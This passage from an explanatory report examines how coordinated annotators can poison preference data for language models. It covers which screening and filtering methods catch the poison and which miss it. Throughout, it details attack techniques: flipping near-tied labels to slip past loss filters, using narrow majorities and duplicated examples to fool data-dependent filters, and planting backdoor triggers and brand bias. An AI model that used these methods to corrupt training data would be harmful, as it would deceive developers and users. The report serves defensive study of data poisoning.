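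The table applies that 68% to a hypothetical screen with 20 hidden repeats, treating each repeat as an independent trial and colluders as matching on all 20. The shares are for a pool containing only colluders and honest annotators. The coin-flipper column shows how well the same cutoff catches people who answer at random.

| Matches required out of 20 | Honest annotators kept | Coin-flippers kept | Colluders' share after starting at 10% | Starting share that gives colluders half |
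| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | 71% | 13% | 13.6% | 41% |
| 14 | 53% | 6% | 17.3% | 35% |
| 16 | 18% | 0.6% | 37.8% | 15% |

The middle row is close to the example with q = 0.5, so a moderate cutoff on a hard task could realistically remove half of the honest annotators. Raising the requirement from 14 matches to 16 removes most of the remaining coin-flippers, but also two thirds of the remaining honest annotators.

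The share of honest annotators who pass a consistency screen also varies by topic. In PluriHarms, 24.2% of annotators rated the two equivalent reactor prompts more than 30 points apart, compared with 5.0% for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs. A screen that judged annotators topic by topic would therefore remove more honest people from technical subjects, which ordinary annotators know least about, and the colluders' share would rise most in those subjects.

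Rating scales can make a consistent annotator look inconsistent. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, proved that averaging ratings on a whole-number scale can reverse a person's real preference between two systems. Suppose a person rounds each judgment up to the next whole number. One system's answers are all worth 2.9 to that person, so they all get a 3. Another system produces equal numbers of answers worth 2.1 and 3.1, which get 3 and 4. The second system has the higher average rating, 3.5 against 3, although its answers are worth only 2.6 on average. A test that compared these ratings with the person's direct choice between the systems would report an inconsistency created by the scale.

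### How well scripted annotators do

An annotator who follows the rule "always prefer eight tablets" passes the order test as easily as the temporal test, because the rule depends on an answer's content, not its position. The rewording test is a little harder because the annotator has to recognise the same claim in different words, but a person or a language model can usually do that.

Automated accounts can be extremely consistent. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), a Llama model labelled the same 1,000 items in two separate runs, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.99 between them, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports similarly high agreement among a model's repeated annotations, even with a setting that adds randomness to its output, but warns that high agreement does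 not guarantee quality.

Survey researchers have tested automated respondents against attention checks, which test whether a respondent is reading but do not measure self-consistency. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, ran three small open models through a test survey 600 times, and all three passed the embedded checks in every run. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a more elaborate system that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of various quality checks.

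Other checks are better at detecting AI agents. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a March 2026 study by Can Çelebi, Christine Exley and colleagues in which 98% of respondents on the recruitment platform Prolific passed a video check, but only 17% of AI agents did. In experiments for *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), commercial AI agents often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys meant for people. But colluding humans can pass checks designed to detect AI. Natalia Pinzón, who studies the integrity of survey data, told Retraction Watch that the challenge extends beyond AI respondents and includes coordinated human fraud (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, 2026).

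The cross-item test is the hardest of the four for a false script to pass, because a false claim has to fit with other facts. If the tablets in the medicine example contain 500 mg each, an annotator who accepts eight tablets a day but also prefers an answer that gives the correct limit of 2,000 mg has contradicted himself. Colluders could avoid this by falsifying their answers to related questions too, but that would leave more false labels for a reviewer to find. The protection depends on the developer including other questions that bear on the attacked claim, which general questions about medicine would not.

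### What the screen still achieves

Removing inconsistent annotators can improve the data even when it raises the colluders' share. Suppose a pool of 100 has 60 careful annotators who are wrong 10% of the time, 30 who flip coins and 10 colluders. Removing all the coin-flippers raises the colluders' share from 10% to 14.3%, and their chance of holding at least three of the five seats on a panel from 0.86% to 2.3%. But the chance that most of a panel votes wrongly, for any reason, falls from 17.7% to 8.2%. Screening is therefore well worth doing on randomly assigned work. The case for it is weaker on a topic that colluders have chosen, where a colluding majority on a panel matters more than the quality of the average label.

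Screening also works well against attackers who only add noise. If the 10% in the table's middle row answered at random instead of following a script, their share would fall to 1.2%. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that such spammers are detectable because their answers don't depend on the correct label. It treats colluders as a harder case because many methods for combining labels assume that annotators' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed.

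Hidden repeats make an attack more work, even when a script can pass them. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in another session. They also recommend 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, so at a rate of 5% each account must judge 300 to 400 items before its score is informative. An attacker with many accounts has to judge that many items on each one. In their example, the repeats cost the developer only $250 on an annotation budget of $5,000.

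That schedule suits a small, stable workforce. Annotators for NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset made only about 19 to 32 judgments each on average, so few of them would have seen enough repeats for a reliable score. Excluding everyone without a score would favour accounts that stay and answer many questions, which dedicated attackers may do more readily than busy professionals.

Weighting annotators often raises the attackers' share less than excluding them does. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest multiplying each annotator's contribution to the reward model's loss by a reliability score. The share formula still applies, with p and q as the average weights of colluders and honest annotators. If the weight is the match rate, honest annotators who match 68% of the time get 0.68 and colluders get 1, so a 10% share becomes 14.0% of the total weight. This is lower than the 17.3% that results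 from a 14-match cutoff, but coin-flippers keep half their influence.

A developer might instead rescale the weights so that a coin-flipper's 50% counts as zero and a perfect record counts as one. Honest annotators would then get a weight of only 0.36, and the colluders' share would rise to 23.6%. A weighting scheme that is strict about noise can therefore help a consistent attacker more than removing inconsistent annotators would. Attackers can also build a reliable record on other tasks. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) describes an attack that made malicious workers resemble normal ones while increasing errors on items the attacker had chosen.

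Ghafouri and colleagues concede that consistency is "necessary but not sufficient for validity". Detecting annotators who consistently apply the wrong criterion requires interviewing them or comparing how different groups respond to the same item. Those methods are meant to find honest differences in interpretation, and colluders could all give an interviewer the same plausible account. The researchers advise reviewing flagged annotators before excluding any, and say it is still unknown whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves a reward model.

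## Can poison mislead a model that is used to filter the data?

Poison can mislead a filtering model that was trained on the same data. If attackers supply most of the labels on a topic, the model learns to prefer their answer, and the filter then flags the honest labels for contradicting it. A model trained on separate data avoids this problem but makes other errors.

### Three ways to check a label against a model

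The reward-gap filter comes from a team at Fudan University. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same preference data, changing only the order of the examples. For each pair they computed

gap = score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected answer

and averaged it over the ten models. A negative average means that the models score the rejected answer higher, even though they trained on the opposite label. About 25% of the pairs in Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of crowdworkers' choices, had negative averages.

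On ordinary data, the gap is a good guide to which labels are wrong. Wang and colleagues compared the dataset's validation labels with GPT-4's choices. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the labels on the 500 pairs with the largest gaps, 54.4% on pairs with gaps near zero, and 16.4% on the 500 pairs with the most negative gaps. The researchers note that normal preferences make up most of the data and that the models do not rely too heavily on the wrong ones. Coordinated poisoners can make wrong preferences the majority on the topics they choose.

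Yeh and Li average the gaps of eight such models, then remove or flip a fixed share of pairs with the smallest gaps, whether or not those gaps are negative.

Their voting filter relies on six outside reward models instead. Under the majority rule, the filter removes a label if at least four models vote against it, so a false label survives if three models are wrong. Under the unanimous rule, all six must vote against a label, so a false label survives if just one model is wrong, but the filter removes a correct label only if all six are wrong.

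In the judge filter, GPT-4o rates each of the two answers from 1 to 10, with the answers shown in random order. The filter flags the label if the rejected answer gets the higher rating.

### What PrefCleanBench measured

Yeh and Li's benchmark, PrefCleanBench, compares 13 cleaning methods. Eight are versions of the three filters above, and the other five use rules of thumb based on features such as prompt complexity. Yeh and Li cleaned four datasets with each method, used DPO to train Llama 3 8B on each cleaned dataset, and compared it with the same model trained on the uncleaned data. GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to 200 test prompts, and a separate reward model scored the answers. The table gives the average reward model scores, where higher is better.

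| Method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
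| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |

Removal by majority vote had the highest average score on all four datasets. Across these filters, removal beat no cleaning in 11 of 16 cases. Flipping beat no cleaning in only three, and in one of those the margin was too small to show in the table.

Yeh and Li explain that flipping a label only helps when the annotator picked the wrong answer. They read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged, and many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. A model can learn little from such pairs, whichever answer is ranked first. Some flagged labels were also correct, so flipping them created new errors.

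Their explanation for why six voters beat one judge is less convincing. They argue that when both answers are harmful, a single judge keeps the pair about half the time, while a committee splits and is more likely to remove it. But if six models voted by coin flip, at least four would vote against the label only 34% of the time, so the committee would keep more of these pairs than the judge. The unanimous rule's results are also puzzling. The majority rule removes every pair that the unanimous rule does, plus others, yet on PKU-SafeRLHF the majority rule raised the score by a third while the unanimous rule nearly halved it. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how many wrong labels each filter caught.

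Neither Yeh and Li nor the Fudan team tested an attack. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) observes that work on noisy preferences typically studies random errors rather than an attacker who chooses which comparisons to corrupt. Yeh and Li also had no verified labels, so they could not measure what share of the unreliable pairs a filter caught or how many good ones it removed. PrefCleanBench therefore supports using majority-vote removal to clean ordinary data, but it does not measure how much poison the method keeps or how many honest corrections it removes.

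### Sixty poisoned pairs against forty honest ones

A small hypothetical case shows how the reward-gap filter can fail. A dataset has 10,000 preference pairs, 100 of them about the medicine dose from earlier sections. Each of the 100 contains one answer with the correct limit of four tablets and one with the false limit of eight. Attackers supplied 60 of these pairs, which favor eight, and honest annotators supplied the other 40, which favor four.

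Suppose the reward model has a single number to learn on this topic: g, the score of the false answer minus the score of the correct one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the total loss on the 100 pairs is

L(g) = 60 × log(1 + exp(−g)) + 40 × log(1 + exp(g)).

The loss is lowest where the model's probability of preferring the false answer matches its share of the labels:

exp(g) / (1 + exp(g)) = 0.6, so g = ln(60/40) = 0.405.

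Every poisoned pair now has a gap of +0.405 and every honest pair a gap of −0.405. If the developer removes all pairs with negative gaps, this deletes the 40 honest pairs and leaves the 60 poisoned ones. If the developer flips the honest pairs instead, all 100 pairs favor eight tablets.

Either treatment makes the final model worse. Before filtering, the data supports a mild 60% preference for the false answer. After filtering, every label on the topic favors the false answer, so the best-fitting g has no upper limit.

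The developer would see little sign of this in the dataset as a whole. The 60 poisoned pairs are 0.6% of the data, and even after flipping, only 1% of the labels are false. Averaging eight or ten reward models does not help, because they all learn from the same 60 poisoned pairs and 40 correctly labeled ones.

The filter removes every pair that disagrees with the majority, however narrow that majority is. With 51 poisoned pairs and 49 honest ones, g is only 0.04, but the filter removes all 49 honest pairs. If the numbers were reversed, it would remove all the poisoned pairs instead. This is why the method can work well against scattered mistakes and still fail on a topic where attackers have a narrow majority.

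### What the small case leaves out

Above all, the one-number model omits what a real reward model learns from other topics. The other 9,900 pairs may teach it to prefer accurate or cautious answers, and it starts from a language model that may already know the dose. Suppose this knowledge counts for as much as m extra honest pairs on the topic. The fit becomes

g = ln(60 / (40 + m)),

which turns negative once m exceeds 20. The filter then removes the poison and keeps the honest pairs.

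What the model learns from other topics can also help the attackers. If annotators usually prefer confident prose and the false answers sound more confident, training on the rest of the dataset raises g. If this has the same effect as 15 more poisoned pairs, attackers with 30 pairs of their own can outweigh 40 honest ones. The 60/40 case is therefore not a general threshold for a successful attack.

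A real reward model can also treat the 100 pairs differently because their prompts and answers differ, so it may learn the false dose only for some wordings. Still, topic-specific poison can work. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes an attack that reverses labels on a chosen topic, and the reward model then learns the wrong preferences on that topic.

The outcome also depends on how many pairs are removed. Yeh and Li remove between 10% and 40% of pairs, not every pair with a negative gap. If a quarter of the 10,000 pairs had negative gaps, as in Anthropic-HH, a 30% cut would remove all of those, including the 40 honest pairs. A 10% cut might leave the honest pairs in, because many other pairs could have gaps well below −0.405. A cut larger than 30% might also remove the poisoned pairs, leaving no pairs on the topic.

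Finally, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that reward models tend to memorise the wrong patterns in noisy data. A large model that memorised all 100 labels would give every pair a positive gap, so a filter that removed only pairs with negative gaps would remove nothing. Developers can avoid this by scoring each pair with a model that was not trained on it. But if they split the dataset at random, the training part will still contain about 60 poisoned pairs for every 40 honest ones.

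### Outside models with a shared past

Outside reward models and judges are not trained on the 60 poisoned pairs, so the attackers' majority on the topic does not affect how these models vote. If the models can identify the right dose, they can reject all 60. To win their votes, attackers would have to corrupt the models' own training data or choose false answers that the models already rate above the correct ones.

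However, the six models should not be counted as six independent opinions. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, a popular leaderboard, use the same base model or very similar training data. Many belong to the Skywork-Reward series or derive from it. Yeh and Li chose their six voters from this leaderboard, and at least four belong to that family, enough for a majority on their own.

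The table assumes that each model prefers the wrong answer 20% of the time. The middle columns treat the six models as independent, and the last two assume four of them always vote the same way. The figures are calculated from these assumptions, not measured, and real models fall somewhere between the two extremes.

| Voting rule | False labels kept, independent | Correct labels removed, independent | False labels kept, four vote together | Correct labels removed, four vote together |
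| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | 9.9% | 1.7% | 20% | 20% |
| Unanimous | 73.8% | Under 0.01% | 48.8% | 0.8% |

When four models vote together, the majority rule is no better than a single model. Attackers also only have to target one family of datasets instead of several separate training sets. Many of these datasets are public, like the ones the attacker in *Best-of-Venom* could add pairs to.

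Some evidence suggests that combining related models does little to improve filtering. Liu and colleagues compared the filtering decisions of two older Skywork models with human judgments. People agreed with 69% of the labels kept by one model, 72% of those kept by the other, and 71% of those kept by the two combined.

Reward models can share blind spots even without poisoned training data. RM-Bench, a test of reward models, includes hard pairs in which the worse answer has the better style, like the false answer with smoother prose in the medicine example. According to Liu and colleagues' results, four of PrefCleanBench's six voters scored between 42% and 56% on these pairs, where guessing would score 50%. Two of Liu and colleagues' own newer models scored 86.5% and 93.5% on the same pairs.

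Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, found another weakness in older reward models. They paired similar prompts that need different answers, such as what RAM stands for and what ROM stands for. A model passed if it scored the right answer to a prompt above the answer to the other prompt in the pair. Models built on LLaMA 7B passed 53.6% of the time, compared with 82.8% for people. The same models were 75.6% accurate on ordinary test pairs, so the usual accuracy check did not reveal the problem.

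The judge filter is more useful than its results with GPT-4o suggest, because stronger judges know more. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs with objectively correct answers, GPT-4o scored 59.8% and OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 86.2%. Both models are now old. But even a strong judge may lack recent or specialised facts, and it would then reject honest corrections that depend on them.

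An evaluation can also miss errors that its models share with the filter. PrefCleanBench used GPT-4o both to filter the data and to compare the resulting models. Its main scoring model also derives from the Skywork family. To check the scores, Yeh and Li used two other reward models, one of which again ranked majority-vote removal first on all four datasets. They also compared GPT-4o's choices with human choices on 50 examples and found high agreement. These checks support the general ranking, but they would probably miss a false claim about one medicine.

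### Labels that predict one another

Some methods ignore the annotators' labels and look for consistency in a model's own judgments. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that predict one another according to a pretrained language model. ICM gives each set the score

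U = α × (sum of log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two terms. The search begins with about eight random labels. At each step, ICM picks an example, gives it the label that the model considers most likely given the rest, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, but less often as the search goes on.

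The results are good evidence that consistency can reveal the truth. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, a model trained on ICM's labels reached 90.9% accuracy, compared with 92.0% for one trained on the correct labels. On Alpaca, which asks for the more helpful and harmless of two answers, the model trained on ICM's labels reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for one trained on crowdsourced human labels.

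This success does not show that consistent human labels are reliable. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains that methods such as ICM measure coherence under a pretrained model, which acts as prior knowledge. The evidence comes from pretraining, which poisoners cannot change if they only submit preference labels.

The reported failures show what can go wrong with consistency as a guide:

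- **Facts or preferences the model does not have.** Wen and colleagues built a dataset in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem pointed to the sun. An honest correction based on a new safety warning could look just as arbitrary.
- **Agreement without content.** On Alpaca, ICM almost always gave every example the same label when the researchers removed the rule that "A is better than B" contradicts "B is better than A". The rule fixed this, but it would not stop colluders, because "always prefer eight tablets" never contradicts itself.
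- **A bad starting point.** ICM lost only some accuracy when all of its few starting labels were wrong. But when the researchers started with random labels on every example, or with the model's untrained guesses, the search often got stuck. A poisoned dataset likewise starts with a label on every pair.
- **Skills the model lacks.** An assistant trained with an ICM reward model matched one trained with human labels on average, but scored lower on math and code. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were better on those tasks.

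The version for large datasets closely resembles a repeated flip filter. It divides the data into parts, trains on all but one, relabels the part left out and repeats. The published version starts with the model's own labels. If a developer started with the annotators' labels instead, and the model had no other knowledge of the dose, the 60/40 case would probably become 100/0 in the first round, leaving no disagreement for later rounds to correct.

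A model may also follow the wrong pattern. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods related to ICM, though not ICM itself. When they added a line to math problems saying that a character agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. When they asked whether political statements were true, most methods' labels matched the statements' political leaning better than whether they were true. Combining several predictors only partly helped. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed, since people use these methods where they have no correct labels to check against.

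### Filtering with human-checked labels

Skywork-Reward-V2 is a set of reward models built by the company Skywork AI. Its data pipeline uses human-checked labels to filter a much larger dataset. In the first stage, fewer than 20 trained annotators checked preference pairs with the help of search engines and language models, producing what Liu and colleagues call gold labels. Language models then used similar gold examples to label more pairs, producing silver labels.

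The second stage uses two reward models. The "best" model trained on silver labels, and the researchers chose the version that was most accurate on the gold labels. The "gold" model trained only on human-checked labels. Together they filter tens of millions of public pairs in two ways:

1. If the best model gives a pair's label a probability above 50%, the pair skips further annotation. Otherwise, language models judge it again with similar gold examples in view.
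2. A label passes the stricter check only if the gold model agrees with it and either the best model or the language-model judges agree too. About 5 million pairs passed.

Liu and colleagues also flipped discarded labels and used some of them in an experimental model. They tested the filter by asking people to judge samples of the kept and flipped pairs.

| Model used to filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with flipped labels |
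| --- | --- | --- |
| Two older Skywork models | 71% | 60% |
| Best model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold models | 86% | 92% |

These figures help explain why flipping did harm in PrefCleanBench but helped here. About 40 of every 100 labels flipped using the older models would be wrong, compared with about eight using the best and gold models together. A comparison without human guidance supports this explanation. After eight rounds of first-stage filtering, flipping the discarded labels raised the average benchmark score from 79.0 to 83.0 with human guidance, but only from 74.2 to 74.5 without it.

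Liu and colleagues did not test an attacker, but their rules show what one would need. Adding 60 false labels to the second-stage pool would not change the gold model, because it never trains on that pool. To pass the stricter check, the attackers would have to corrupt enough gold labels to change the gold model's answer, and get either the best model or the judges to agree with the false label. Corrupting gold labels might do both, because the same labels guide the judges and help select the best model. The first check does not require the gold model's agreement, so a false label that the best model agrees with would never reach the judges.

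Attackers could also get their data past the filter without corrupting anything, if the gold model is already wrong about their topic. People disagreed with 14% of the labels the two models kept. The pipeline looks for new examples to annotate near its existing gold examples, especially the ones the current reward model gets wrong. If no gold example resembles the medicine question, the pipeline is unlikely to send it to a human, and the gold model must judge the dose using what it learned from other data.

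A small set of clean labels therefore does not guarantee a clean result. *CleanRM* (2026), which also trains reward models on noisy labels plus a few clean ones, notes that errors are more likely on some pairs than on others. It says most earlier methods of this kind either rely on rules of thumb or lack proof that the model learns what it would have learned from fully clean data.

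## Has poisoned preference data survived filters in experiments?

In three experiments on language models, poisoned preference data survived most of the filters researchers tried. Those filters looked for pairs with unusual text or a poor fit to the trained model, and none compared annotators with one another. A fourth experiment ran no filter, but its published figures imply that filtering with a reward model trained on the poisoned data would have kept a larger share of the poisoned pairs than of the honest ones. Work on classifiers had shown a similar weakness several years earlier.

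### Fixed filters and filters computed from the data

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) studied programs that sort items into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. In their setting, an attacker adds false training examples, and the developer deletes outliers before training. They distinguished fixed filters, whose rules the poison cannot change, from data-dependent filters, which derive their rules from the data they are cleaning. A fixed filter might accept only documents made up of approved words. A data-dependent filter might delete examples that are far from the average of their class, but an attacker can move that average.

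One experiment compared a fixed filter with a data-dependent one on images of handwritten 1s and 7s. The fixed filter used the true class averages, which no real developer would know. Even with poison equal to 30% of the clean data, the classifier's error was at most 4%. When the filter instead computed the averages from the poisoned data, the same amount of poison raised the error by 37 percentage points. The data-dependent filter held up with 5% poison or less.

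A fixed filter can still fail, even when it uses the true averages, as it again did in a test on IMDB film reviews. There, 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%. Positive and negative reviews overlap so much that false examples can fall among the honest ones. Preference pairs are probably more like reviews than digits, since a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one.

The HelpSteer panel rule and the reward-gap method are data-dependent, because the colluders' labels are part of the calculation. Outside reward models act as a fixed filter as long as attackers cannot reach their training data. A self-consistency test that requires 14 matches out of 20 is also fixed. A rule that keeps the more consistent half of annotators is data-dependent, because its cutoff depends on who is in the pool.

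### Why a cluster of poison looks normal

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks to evade five data-dependent filters. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% on the Enron email dataset, and a review classifier's error from 12% to 29% on IMDB. Older attacks, which ignored the filters, failed against them. The new attackers knew a lot, including the clean data, the training method and the test set.

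Part of Koh and colleagues' method was to concentrate the poison in very few distinct examples. They proved that two are enough for two common types of linear classifier if the filter's boundary is fixed and has a suitable shape. One example per class, copied as often as necessary, can then have the same effect as any scattered set of the same total size.

Copies help poison pass three common tests. The numbers below are invented to show how.

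- **Nearest neighbours.** The filter deletes an example if its fifth-nearest neighbour is far away. A lone false example in an empty region fails this test. Six copies of it pass, because each has five neighbours at distance zero.
- **Training loss.** The filter trains a model on everything and deletes the examples that fit worst. Suppose a score g affects only the false examples, and training minimises n × log(1 + exp(−g)) + g²/2, where n is the number of copies and the last term penalises large scores. With one copy, the best g is 0.40 and the example keeps a loss of 0.51. With 50 copies, the best g is 2.82 and each copy has a loss of only 0.06.
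- **Singular values.** The filter finds the main directions in which the data vary and deletes examples that lie far outside them. Suppose the honest examples' squared distances from the origin add up to 10,000, and the filter keeps enough directions to cover 95% of the total. One false example at distance 10 in a new direction adds 100, or 1%, so the filter can ignore that direction and delete the example. Thirty copies add 3,000, or 23%. The filter must then keep the direction, and the copies no longer stand out.

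Two extreme ratings can pass a filter that would reject either one alone, which is known as the masking effect. The same filter can reject a correct label if nobody else repeats it.

Filters that measure distance from a class average are harder to evade with a small cluster of poisoned examples, because a few examples barely move the average. Koh and colleagues attacked such filters by searching for the most damaging examples that still fell within the filter's limits. They also found that stronger regularisation, which should reduce the influence of any single example, could make a classifier more vulnerable, because the classifier became less able to fit both the poisoned and the honest data.

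These attackers wrote whole examples, while an annotator can usually only choose a label. Flipping labels was a weak attack against the filters in the experiments of Steinhardt and colleagues, but flips alone were enough in attacks on preference data.

### Ninety flipped labels

Wu and colleagues tested the promotion and demotion attacks described earlier on a reward model based on LLaMA-7B, trained on 30,000 preference pairs labelled for which answer was less harmful. To make the task hard, they tried to promote the answer that a clean reward model scored lowest and demote the one it scored highest. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, about 90, gave both attacks a 100% success rate and barely changed the model's overall accuracy. They ran the experiment only once because of its cost.

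The effect carried over to a chatbot trained with the poisoned reward model. The chatbot chose a randomly selected target answer less than 1% of the time without an attack, 93% of the time with 1% of labels flipped, and 99% of the time with 5% flipped.

Wu and colleagues explain that many pairs include the target answer or a very similar one because the dataset has a limited set of prompts and answers. The attack flips labels on these pairs, so poisoning 0.3% of the whole dataset can mean poisoning a large share of them.

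They then tried three defences. Spectral outlier removal removes pairs that stand out along the data's main direction of variation. High-loss removal deletes the pairs that the trained model fits worst. ALIBI randomises labels and then corrects for the randomness statistically, so it is not a filter. The table also shows the defences' results outside language models.

| Setting | Spectral outlier removal | High-loss removal | ALIBI |
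| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot safety, 0.3% of labels flipped | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Simulated robots | Little effect in most cases | Little effect in most cases | Helped in two of three environments |
| Atari games | Generally ineffective | Usually close to ALIBI | Best of the three, but limited |
| Amazon product reviews | Little effect | Little effect | With 10% flipped, cut success from 100% to about 60% for promotion and 40% for demotion |

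High-loss removal failed on the chatbot data even though it relied on information a real developer would not have, the number of pairs the attacker had flipped. It deleted one and a half times that many pairs.

The 0.3% of labels does not translate directly into a number of people, because the simulated attacker could flip any label in the dataset, whereas an annotator can only mislabel the pairs that he or she receives. Wu and colleagues point out that just 70 annotators produced the full version of their safety dataset, about 330,000 question-answer pairs, so four malicious ones could poison nearly 6% of it. But if the developer assigned pairs at random, those four would see only about 6% of the pairs containing the target answer, and honest annotators would label the rest.

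Some evidence suggests that attackers can cope with such limits. When Wu and colleagues let the attacker see and change only part of the data, the attack's success fell fairly slowly, but they tested this on the robots and Atari games, not on the chatbot data. They also recommend collecting many judgments per query and taking the majority vote, but did not test this against colluders.

### Which flipped labels a loss filter misses

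In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a chatbot give longer answers, which cost users more where companies charge by length. Their attack, RankPoison, flipped 5% of the labels in the same safety dataset. The poisoned chatbot gave a longer answer than the clean one on 73.1% of prompts, and the average answer grew from 63 tokens (words or parts of words) to 86. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%.

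The researchers then removed the 5% of pairs with the highest training loss and trained again. The average length fell to 77 tokens, so the filter undid about 39% of the increase. But the share of harmful answers rose further, to 12.0%. The filter may have deleted honest pairs that taught the chatbot to be safe, although Wang and colleagues did not report how many of the deleted pairs were honest.

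RankPoison is hard for a loss filter to catch because it flips only pairs whose two answers get similar scores from a clean reward model. If that model scores the chosen answer d points above the rejected one, flipping the label raises the pair's loss from log(1 + exp(−d)) to log(1 + exp(d)), an increase of exactly d. If d is 3, the loss jumps from 0.05 to 3.05, and the pair stands out. If d is 0.2, the loss rises from 0.60 to 0.80, which is easy to miss. Without the restriction to similar scores, the poisoned chatbot gave longer answers on 82.4% of prompts instead of 73.1%, but harmful answers reached 16.7%, which a developer would be more likely to notice.

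In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) made the opposite choice and flipped the pairs on which a clean model was most confident. Their main attack planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger. They trained models with DPO on 42,537 preference pairs from Anthropic's public dataset, and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the models' answers from 1 to 5.

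Choosing the pairs carefully greatly reduced the amount of poisoned data the attack needed. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, or about 212 pairs, Llama 2 7B scored 3.42 after five passes through the data. With randomly chosen pairs, it scored 2.26 at the same share and needed 4% poison to reach 3.43. But the best pairs for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for the two other models tested, so an attacker who does not know which model the developer will train loses much of this advantage.

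Pathmanathan and colleagues tried four ways of finding the poison when it made up 5% of the data:

- In a spectral test, poisoned pairs did not separate from clean ones as they often do in image datasets.
- They grouped pairs by gradient, meaning the direction in which each pair pushes the model's parameters. The groups that consisted mostly of poison had only one to five members.
- Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest loss missed most of the poison, however the attacker had chosen it.
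- Removing low-loss pairs caught about 60% of the poison when the attacker had flipped the model's most confident pairs, but did poorly against two other ways of choosing them.

In the third result, flipping clear pairs didn't produce the very high losses it would under a clean model, because the filter took its losses from a model that had already trained on the poison and learned to fit it. This makes the filter data-dependent in the sense of Steinhardt and colleagues. A model trained on separate data would probably have ranked these pairs among the first to remove. Judging by Rando and Tramèr's *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), the trigger would not have reduced that model's accuracy, since their clean reward model was 73% accurate with or without their trigger. A filter using that model would still struggle with RankPoison, since a clean model scores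 those pairs as nearly tied.

Removing low-loss pairs is a less useful defence than its 60% catch rate suggests. If it also deleted 10% of the data, about 850 of the 2,127 poisoned pairs would remain, or 2.2% of the remaining data. On the same model, Mistral 7B, 1% poison had already done most of the harm that 4% did. The filter would also have deleted about 3,000 clean pairs that the model fitted well, and a developer who did not suspect this particular attack would have little reason to delete them.

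### What a reward model would have kept

The attack in *Best-of-Venom* adds new pairs instead of flipping labels. Baumgärtner and colleagues wanted a chatbot to mention a target such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer, either favourably or unfavourably. They used three kinds of poisoned pair:

1. A reply that mentions the target in the wanted tone beats a reply that people had rejected.
2. The same wanted reply beats a contrast reply, which mentions the target in the opposite tone.
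3. The rejected reply beats the contrast reply.

The three kinds of pair form a single ranking, with the wanted reply first, the rejected reply second and the contrast reply last, so a search for contradictions would find none. The ranking also made the attack more precise. When the researchers poisoned HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset, with only the first kind of pair, the reward model learned to reward any mention of the target. It scored people's original choice above a contrast reply only 0.6% of the time, compared with 78.7% when the poison included all three kinds.

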